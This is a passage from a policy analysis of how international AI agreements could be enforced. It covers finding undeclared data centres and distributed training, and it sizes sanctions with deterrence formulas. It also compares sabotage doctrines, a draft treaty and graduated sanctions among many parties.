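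### Finding undeclared data centres

A meter or recording device is no help in a building the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. It compares eight sets of proposals and finds that most of the attention goes to monitoring declared chips.

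They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. The verifier can monitor or track each known chip however few a violation requires, but a small number of hidden chips can fit in a smaller building, and smaller buildings are more numerous and harder to find.

Satellites are the main tool for finding large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise AI data centres by a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for notifying the Commission, and almost ten months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A site barely large enough for satellites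 to detect reliably could therefore train a model that the laws already cover.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined violator might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think this would be difficult at the upper end. Even some ordinary data centres are hard to recognise. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

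Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Inspectors would therefore have to visit the candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and an international inspectorate could probably visit that many. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, but many ordinary commercial buildings also use that much power.

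Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of what outsiders can find. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This isn't a detection rate for hidden sites, because many owners publicise their data centres and a violator would not. An inspectorate might still find more than Epoch AI, which started with the largest sites and with the United States, and can't order inspections.

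In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely place to hide a data center and find that they would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance.

### Chips with no known owner

The verifier can also look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that estimates who has bought the world's leading AI chips. In the version they used, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips belonged to identified companies. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

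Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden facility. It is very generous, because a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000, and most of them are probably doing ordinary work for owners that Epoch AI hasn't identified. Still, a violator would need only 1 per cent of them to fill a site near the smallest size that satellites can find.

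The number of missing chips doesn't have to keep growing. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. If a regime tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, inspectors would only need to look for hidden chips made before the agreement began. A violator would then have to rely on ageing hardware or take new chips from a monitored supply chain. This is probably the best reason to expect that detection could improve over time.

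### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips exchange results so often. Newer methods let groups of chips in different places work separately and exchange results only occasionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion weights that was trained across four regions of the United States and did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), splitting training across a few sites adds very little to the computing required. However, each site used to train a frontier model might still be large enough to detect.

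Costs rise steeply when the sites are very small. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a violator that keeps every site below the computing power of 16 H100s, the strictest registration limit in the literature. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre, and the hardware would cost about $31 million. For 10²⁶ operations, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth as many operations, because small sites limit how large a model can be.

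These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of 10²⁵. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 groups of chips, while some of the simulated violators use thousands of sites. Rahman is confident that spreading out a run can defeat existing and proposed thresholds, but much less sure of the cost at the largest scales.

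Regulators can make this route more expensive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, proposed the 16-chip limit as part of an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommends also requiring sites to register if their chips together have more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimated that this would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper estimates the cost increase at about 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

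### Informants, spies and inspectors

Every extra site needs people to install and maintain it, and any of them might report it. If each person who knew about a project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 39 per cent with 50 people and 99 per cent with 500. But colleagues influence one another, and a government can select loyal staff and threaten the rest. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states.

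Rewards could encourage more people to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends copying a programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling. But mild penalties would fund only small rewards, so lowering f would also lower p unless the regime had another source of money to pay informants well.

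*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. Scher thinks AI projects would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs that take up much physical space. But large purchases leave financial records, and Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment.

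A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. From 2011, the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year, but the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, without that country having a right to refuse. No member has used this power, perhaps because accusing another government is politically risky. A legal power to inspect therefore adds little certainty unless states are willing to use it.

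No one has published an estimate of the chance that satellites, chip records, informants and spies would together expose a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten say public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies can do. The chance probably differs greatly between a company in an open society and a secretive government.

### The route a violator chooses

A violator can look for the route with the best combination of cost and risk. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from an undeclared run in a declared data centre, where the chance of detection is 99 per cent. Using a hidden site would cost an extra $10 million but lower the chance of detection to 40 per cent. Every detection leads to a penalty of $120 million, including any confiscated gains. The 40 per cent is illustrative, as are the other figures in the table.

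| Route | Gain before any penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre | $100 million | 99% | $119 million | −$19 million |
| Hidden site | $90 million | 40% | $48 million | +$42 million |
| Many small sites | $0 | 10% | $12 million | −$12 million |

The penalty deters the developer from training in the declared data centre, but the developer can still expect to make $42 million by building the hidden site. Raising detection in declared data centres from 99 to 99.9 per cent would not change this. To deter the developer from using the hidden site, the regime would have to raise the chance of finding it above 75 per cent, the extra cost above $52 million, or the penalty above $225 million.

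The small sites are the hardest to find, but the developer doesn't use them because they cost too much. With several routes available, the penalty has to satisfy

f > gᵢ / pᵢ

for every route i, where gᵢ is the gain from that route and pᵢ the chance of punishment. The lowest p therefore isn't always the most dangerous, because an expensive route also has a lower g. But the extra cost is a weaker deterrent when the model is worth more. If the model were worth another $200 million, all three routes would be profitable at this penalty.

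Monitoring declared data centres is still useful in this example because it forces the developer to spend $10 million more and to obtain chips and staff secretly, which many developers couldn't do. It also protects against employees starting an unauthorised run on their company's existing chips. However, a government or rich company that can build a hidden site can lower its chance of detection from 99 to 40 per cent.

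### If training needs fewer chips

Hiding a facility becomes easier as training methods improve. Rahman uses a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, and the site could then be too small for satellites to find reliably. At a factor of six each year, this would take about 15 months. More efficient chips would shorten the time further, because they fit more computing into a 10-megawatt site.

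In the example, suppose that smaller hidden sites halve both the chance of detection, to 20 per cent, and the extra cost, to $5 million. The penalty needed to deter the developer then rises from $225 million to $475 million, even though the checks in declared data centres work as well as before.

An agreement could slow this trend by restricting research into better training methods. Rahman assumes that efficiency would then improve by only 50 per cent a year, so the fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take almost six years. But limits on research may be harder to verify than limits on training. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Some ideas work only at larger scales, and experiments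 to test them would be easier to detect.

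## How large a sanction must be: one undeclared training run worked through

The gains in the examples so far were small by the standards of frontier AI. Suppose a risk-neutral developer would gain g = $10 billion from an undeclared run, after paying for the computing. This figure is invented, but it is less than OpenAI's revenue for 2025. Let F be the sanction the authorities impose on top of anything the developer loses when they stop the run, and let p be the chance that they detect and punish the run.

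### If the developer keeps the gain

Suppose the authorities discover the run only after the developer has finished the model and profited from it. They can impose a sanction but can't take back the gain. The developer gets g whatever happens and pays F with probability p, so on average it makes g − p × F. It does better to obey when

F > g / p.

At p = 10 per cent the sanction must exceed $100 billion, and at p = 99 per cent it must exceed $10.1 billion. Greater certainty shrinks the multiplier, 1/p, which makes up for violations that go unpunished. But the sanction must still exceed the gain, so even at p = 1 it must be more than $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum fine for a violation. Near-certain detection is therefore not enough to make mild sanctions work.

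### If the authorities stop the run

Now suppose the authorities detect the run after the developer has spent k = $50 million on it, and stop it before it produces anything useful. A developer that escapes detection still makes g, but one that the authorities catch gains nothing, loses k and pays F. On average it makes (1 − p) × g − p × (k + F). This is below zero when

F > ((1 − p) / p) × g − k.

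The fraction is the number of runs that escape for each one the authorities catch. At p = 10 per cent, nine escape for each one caught, so the sanction and the lost $50 million must together exceed nine times the $10 billion gain. At p = 99 per cent, they must exceed 1/99 of the gain, or about $101 million. The developer has already lost $50 million of that, so the sanction must exceed about $51 million.

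| Chance of detection and punishment (p) | Sanction needed if the developer keeps the gain | Sanction needed if the authorities stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 95% | $10.5 billion | $476 million |
| 99% | $10.1 billion | $51 million |
| 99.5% | $10.05 billion | $0.3 million |

Just above 99.5 per cent, the wasted $50 million deters the developer without any further sanction. This is close to Bentham's case, in which nobody commits a crime whose proceeds they are sure to lose.

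The $51 million figure is very sensitive to p. If the authorities believe p is 99 per cent and set the sanction at $60 million, but p is really 98 per cent, they fail to deter the developer, because the sanction needed is $154 million. Nobody has measured p for a real data centre that precisely. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter caught at least 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day. At p = 87 per cent, the sanction would have to be about $1.5 billion, ignoring the extra cost of the disguise. A cautious regime would probably choose a figure in this range, which is well below $10 billion but far above the fines in the American frontier AI laws.

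### If the halt comes too late

A halt removes the gain only if the developer has nothing valuable left afterwards. A model is a file, and a developer that has copied it elsewhere can keep using it after inspectors delete the original. Let u be the share of detected runs in which the developer has already secured a usable copy. These developers pay F but keep g, and the condition becomes

F > ((1 − p) / p + u) × g − (1 − u) × k.

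Each percentage point of u adds about $100 million to the required sanction. At p = 99 per cent, the sanction rises from $51 million to $152 million if one detected developer in 100 has a copy, and to $1.06 billion if one in ten does. If they all do, it is $10.1 billion again. Mild sanctions can therefore deter this developer only if detection is nearly certain, comes early and leads to an effective halt.

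An unfinished model may also be worth copying. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training at Anthropic as having two stages. A model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. If the authorities stopped a developer between the stages, it could copy the model and carry out the second stage elsewhere. To prevent this, the regime would have to control what leaves the building as well as what the chips compute.

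The developer also keeps what it has learned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest went to experiments. A developer that already knows which methods work can start again more cheaply, so its second attempt may bring a larger net gain than the first and require a larger sanction.

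### What $50 million buys in 2026

Estimates of training costs vary widely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An older Epoch AI forecast projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A $50 million loss would be a tenth of the cost of a $500 million run, and very little for a leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $50 million about every 11 hours.

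Some of the best models cost less to train. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's report really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Cheaper runs make deterrence harder because the developer risks less money and needs fewer chips.

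These costs also give a rough deadline for the halt. If spending is even, the developer has spent $50 million after about a month, whether the run costs $140 million over three months or $500 million over nine. A month is ample time for a power meter that usually detects training within a day, but it leaves much less margin for a search that relies on satellites, informants and inspectors' visits.

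The authorities shouldn't count on having more time in future. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third in a year, the three-month run would take one month on the same chips.

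Oddly, a later halt reduces the sanction the formula requires, because the developer loses more money. If the authorities waited until the developer had spent $150 million on a larger run, no sanction would be needed at p = 99 per cent. But waiting also gives the developer a better model to copy, and each additional percentage point of u reduces deterrence about as much as another $100 million of wasted computing increases it.

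Confiscating the chips is a safer way to increase the developer's loss. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At the same rate, a hidden site a tenth of that size would cost $3.8 billion. If the developer lost all of this as well as the run, a detection chance of about 73 per cent would be enough to deter it without a fine. Confiscation could help with hidden sites, where detection is less certain than at declared ones. It would work less well against a developer that rents its chips or whose chips have lost most of their value with age.

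### Gains too large for a fine

Suppose the hidden run would bring in $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, perhaps because the model could do much of the work that people now do. If the developer keeps the gain, the sanction must exceed $1.01 trillion even at p = 99 per cent, and hardly any company could pay that. If the authorities halt the run early, the sanction must exceed about $10 billion at the same p. A sanction of $51 million would be sufficient again only if the authorities caught all but about one run in 10,000.

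A government might want a lasting military or political lead, which is hard to value in dollars, and might accept trade sanctions that cost it $100 billion to get one. Success could also reduce the penalty, since a government with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay a fine or threaten the countries that impose sanctions. The prospect of punishment then deters the government only to the extent that it expects to fail. In this case, stopping the run matters more than punishing the government for it.

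Stopping a run is a form of incapacitation, like keeping a burglar in prison. Polinsky and Shavell find that incapacitation should continue for as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, regardless of how likely the violator was to be caught. By this reasoning, the authorities should keep a dangerous run stopped until the danger has passed, even if the developer has already paid its fine.

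Harm to others doesn't enter the developer's calculation, but it affects how many failures of deterrence a regime can tolerate. If ten developers each attempt a hidden run and the authorities have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. That would be an excellent record for air pollution, but it might not be good enough if a single model could cause irreversible harm, in which case the regime would need sanctions high enough to deter most attempts.

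It would also have to punish the hidden run itself, without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank that has a 10 per cent chance of bursting and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters the owner as much as a $10 million fine for a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. A hidden AI run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected harm of $10 billion. A company could conceivably pay a $10 billion sanction, but none could pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe.

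### Developers that cannot pay

A violator's wealth also limits how much a fine can take. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people and firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. For example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear only a small part of them.

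If w is the developer's wealth, apart from the gain and the $50 million, the largest sanction that it can pay is w. With an early halt, the authorities can then deter it only if

p > g / (g + k + w).

A developer with $2 billion requires p above 83 per cent, and one with $100 million requires p above 98.5 per cent. If they keep the gain somewhere the authorities can't reach, neither can be deterred at any p, because each has less than $10 billion to lose. An early halt therefore makes it possible to deter developers that could never pay a fine as large as the gain.

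One remedy Shavell considers is to require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm of their activity and might have taken reasonable care. He raises the same objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). For AI, a requirement of $10.1 billion would leave frontier training to a handful of very rich companies. A requirement of $51 million would exclude few developers that can afford such a run, but regulators would need to be very sure of their detection rate to set it that low.

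Compulsory insurance is another remedy. It improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and adjust the premium, but can make customers more careless if the insurer can't. It seems better suited to accidents than to hidden runs, since an insurer that promised to pay the penalty for deliberate concealment would weaken the deterrent. A deposit that the developer forfeits is simpler.

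Shavell suggests that the authorities could also extend liability to parties that have assets of their own and some control over the violator, such as a parent company. A cloud company that rents chips to a start-up might qualify if it can see how the start-up uses them. Shavell's last resort is criminal punishment, because prison can deter someone with no money left to pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that prison may be useful even when the employer is rich, because a company can do little more to a disobedient employee than cut their pay or dismiss them.

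### Leaders who accept long odds

The formulas assume the developer is risk-neutral. At p = 99 per cent and a sanction of $51 million, a hidden run has a 1 per cent chance of gaining $10 billion and a 99 per cent chance of losing $101 million. The expected gain is about zero, but some leaders would take the risk for the small chance of a very large gain.

A leader may also have little left to lose. Suppose the founder of a failing company regards any loss above $1 billion as ruin and doesn't care how much larger it is. Raising the sanction to $5 billion or $50 billion then makes no difference, and p must be above about 90 per cent to deter the founder. The same could be true of a head of government who expects to lose power anyway.

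Others may be overconfident. If a leader thinks the chance of detection is 90 per cent when it is really 99 per cent, the sanction must be $1.06 billion instead of $51 million. Polinsky and Shavell note that people may take time to learn that enforcement has improved. The regime could speed up this learning by staging hidden runs of its own and publishing how many the inspectors found, but not how they found them.

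All of this argues for a sanction well above the minimum. Cheating is not the only thing that a larger sanction discourages, though.

### False alarms and the decision to join

An honest developer also faces a risk of punishment. Let α be the chance that the regime wrongly punishes it in a given year, and B the yearly value of joining, which might include access to chips, permission to sell in member countries and some assurance that rivals aren't cheating. If α × F is greater than B, the developer is better off outside the regime. To keep it in, the sanction must satisfy

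F < B / α.

False alarms also raise the minimum sanction, because obeying now costs α × F on average. If a hidden run takes a year and the developer keeps the gain, it makes g − p × F by cheating, and the two limits together are

g / (p − α) < F < B / α.

With an early halt, the lower limit becomes ((1 − p) × g − p × k) / (p − α).

Suppose the meters monitor 100 separate workloads a year for one developer, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the rate Kimpson and colleagues aimed for. If false alarms are independent, the developer has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one each year. Suppose also that joining the regime is worth $1 billion a year to the developer, and that the regime punishes it once for any year with an alarm. An honest developer would then stay out if the sanction were above about $10 billion. At p = 99 per cent, deterring a developer that keeps its gain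 takes a sanction above $11.2 billion, so no sanction both deters cheats and keeps honest developers in. With an early halt, any sanction between about $57 million and $10 billion does both.

The halt also penalises an honest developer. If a one-gigawatt data centre lasts five years, its $38 billion cost comes to about $21 million a day, so two and a half idle days cost as much as a $51 million sanction. It would be better to stop only the suspicious workload and let the rest of the data centre keep serving customers.

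### Investigating first and punishing mildly at first

An investigation can rule out many false alarms before anyone pays. Kimpson and colleagues mention several harmless causes, including large batches of evaluations and the chips' power management. They suggest a verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each facility, although an operator that knew the list could make its training imitate one of them. Suppose an investigation clears 99 per cent of the honest developers it examines but also 5 per cent of the cheats, who then finish their runs. An honest developer's chance of being punished falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, and the maximum sanction honest developers will accept rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

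The drawback is that p falls from 99 to about 94 per cent, which raises the minimum sanction with an early halt from $57 million to $583 million. The range of workable sanctions is still far wider than before. But when detection is nearly certain, a few wrongful acquittals can weaken deterrence more than all the runs the meters miss. Investigators should therefore keep the suspicious run stopped until they have finished, as long as they work quickly.

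Mild first penalties also protect honest developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongful punishment every year. If the sanction is always $10 billion, a developer's expected loss over two years is $2 billion. If the first sanction is $100 million and only the second is $10 billion, the expected loss falls to $119 million, because two mistakes in a row are rare. But the authorities would have to find and fix the cause of each false alarm, since the same faulty machine could otherwise set off another.

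The first penalty can't be set as low as the authorities like. With an early halt and p = 99 per cent, $100 million is enough to deter a first attempt. At p = 90 per cent it isn't, because a developer might accept the penalty in return for a one-in-ten chance at $10 billion. The threat of a larger penalty next time helps a little. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people have a further reason not to offend the first time if a record would increase the penalty for any later offence. Raising penalties for repeat offences also lets the authorities reserve the harshest sanctions for developers that have shown they are more likely to cheat.

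A lower fine for companies that report themselves would help with runs that employees start without permission. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender faces a $1,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection, an expected fine of $100, so a fine of $99 for confessing is just low enough to make confession worthwhile. If the chance of detection were 99 per cent, the fine for confessing could be almost as high as the full fine. The discount would give a company that discovered an undeclared run on its own chips a reason to report it at once, and the authorities could stop the run before anyone copied the model.

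## Who punishes: sabotage, a treaty authority or many small sanctions

A sanction deters a developer only if the developer expects somebody to impose it. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point about arms control when governments wanted a ban on nuclear tests and argued mostly about how to detect secret ones. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) held that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. Iklé returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that a government may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

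A country that catches a rival testing in secret could resume its own tests, which would leave both sides roughly where they would have been without the treaty. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This response only takes away the gain, so f equals g, and p × f is less than g whenever p is below 1. Leaving aside the effort and expense of trying, the cheater therefore expects to gain unless detection is certain. Iklé concluded that the injured country must go further, for instance by building up its forces, although this is expensive and risks an arms race.

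Rival governments could punish AI governance violations, as could a treaty organisation or many companies and countries that each impose small sanctions.

### Sabotage by rival governments

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to act on their own. They think no great power will let a rival build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it. Each power would therefore disable the other's project before it was finished, and since both know this, neither would try to build it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

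The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Hackers or insiders then secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the government launches an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. The next steps are missile strikes and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so they consider this the default situation between the superpowers, one that needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. Burying a data centre would multiply construction time by three to five and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

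Secret sabotage stops a run but imposes little further penalty. The undeclared run from the previous section would gain its developer $10 billion. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of noticing it and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the run fails 72 per cent of the time. The developer still expects a profit unless each failure costs it more than $3.9 billion. If a missile strike stopped the run and also destroyed a $38 billion data centre, a 21 per cent chance of such a strike would be enough to deter the developer. On these figures, the scheme needs the upper steps of the ladder to deter anyone, although Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

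Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable, so an attacker can pass off sabotage as an ordinary fault, which reduces the diplomatic damage. But a developer that blames its software for a failed run has no reason to think that cheating is risky. Each side therefore has to make its readiness to attack widely known, even if it hides the attacks.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

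Better detection would make this scheme safer, because a government that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers is less likely to attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a facility and report only whether it complies. They also mention off-switches that several countries control jointly. But only the few governments with the necessary spies, hackers and missiles could carry out the sabotage, and in the basic version of the scheme each of them decides for itself whether a rival's project justifies an attack.

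### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, written for MIRI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse.

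An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the rules. The body's director-general could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A government that suspects another of cheating would notify it. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If doubts remained, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", but fines are not among the listed measures.

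Protective Actions include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate and end when the threat ends. The attacker must publish its reasons and can't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A member with credible evidence doesn't need the council's permission to attack, but the council reviews the attack and can punish misuse.

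These terms answer Iklé's question in more detail than most arms treaties do. They would probably work best against countries outside the council. Because inspections need consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had cheated. The other power could then only impose its own sanctions or take a Protective Action, which is close to the sabotage scheme but with rules about when and how to attack.

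The treaty would also treat any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run slightly over the limit could therefore justify the same kinds of action as one a thousand times larger. Only the requirement that the response be proportionate preserves marginal deterrence, the incentive for a violator to keep the run small.

A country could not easily escape punishment by leaving the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips, and it would still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

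They also acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign anything like their draft. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 shows how far off such an agreement is. In its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies promise to develop common evaluation methods, share warnings of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. But the declaration sets no common limit on risk and no penalty, so there is little to enforce. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

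### Many small sanctions

A developer depends on many other organisations, and each could impose a penalty of its own.

| Who acts | What the developer loses | Why they might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of a deposit | The deposit | Little reason, if forfeiture is automatic |
| Chip maker | New chips and technical support | It would lose a large customer |
| Cloud company | Rented computing power | It may have invested in the developer |
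| Business customers | Contracts | They may rely on the developer's model |
| Foreign governments | Permission to sell in their countries | They may fear trade retaliation |

Let sᵢ be the penalty that party i can impose, and aᵢ the chance that it acts once somebody has detected a violation. The expected sanction is the sum over all parties,

F = a₁ × s₁ + a₂ × s₂ + … + aₙ × sₙ.

Spreading a penalty among many parties that act independently makes some punishment almost certain without raising the average penalty. If 20 parties could each impose $10 million and each is 60 per cent likely to act, the expected sanction is 20 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $120 million. A single authority with a $200 million fine and the same 60 per cent chance of acting would produce the same average, but the developer would have a 40 per cent chance of paying nothing. With 20 independent parties, the total would fall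 between $80 million and $160 million about 96 per cent of the time.

The $120 million sanction can deter the developer only if the authorities also stop the run early, as in the previous section, and the chance of being caught is above about 98.3 per cent. If the developer keeps its $10 billion gain, even all 20 parties acting together couldn't deter it. Of the parties in the table, only a cloud company that hosts the run could stop it directly.

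The best-known model for sanctions of this kind comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles of lasting arrangements for sharing such resources, and she returned to them in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2009). One principle is that people who break a rule receive graduated sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Another, as given in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions*, is that the monitors are users themselves or are at least partly accountable to the users. A farmer who takes water out of turn might pay the neighbours a small fine the first time and lose access to the canal only after repeated offences.

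*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies of Ostrom's design principles and found that the evidence generally supports them. But historical records of shared land suggest that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom thought. Commoners who could govern themselves punished one another less, and used graduated sanctions mostly against immediate threats to the resource.

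An AI regime could apply the same idea by keeping part of a developer's deposit when a record is late, suspending chip sales after repeated failures and cutting off cloud access for a hidden training run. The comparison with a fishery is weakest for hidden runs. Neighbours can respond mildly to a first offence because a fishery usually survives one illegal catch and they will meet the offender again. A single hidden run could do irreversible damage or make its developer too powerful for the others to punish.

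### Why the parties might not act

A party that punishes a violator bears the cost alone, while every party shares the benefit. Suppose that a chip supplier would lose $2 million in profit by suspending sales, which would impose a $10 million penalty on the violator. Suppose also that preventing the violations would be worth $20 million to the 20 parties together. The supplier's share of that benefit is $1 million, so it does better to let the others punish. All 20 parties may reason the same way. If the chance that each imposes its $10 million penalty falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the expected total sanction falls from $120 million to $40 million.

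The parties also differ in size, and the organisation with the most power over a developer often has the most to lose by using it. For example, one cloud company might be able to impose $105 million and the other 19 parties $5 million each, so that the maximum is still $200 million. If the cloud company earns so much from the developer that it is only 20 per cent likely to act, and the others remain at 60 per cent, the expected sanction would be $78 million.

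The risk of retaliation has a similar effect. A developer can respond to a company's sanction by moving its business to a competitor, and a government that supports the developer can restrict trade with any country that punishes it. Whoever acts first bears most of this risk, so everyone has a reason to wait for others to act.

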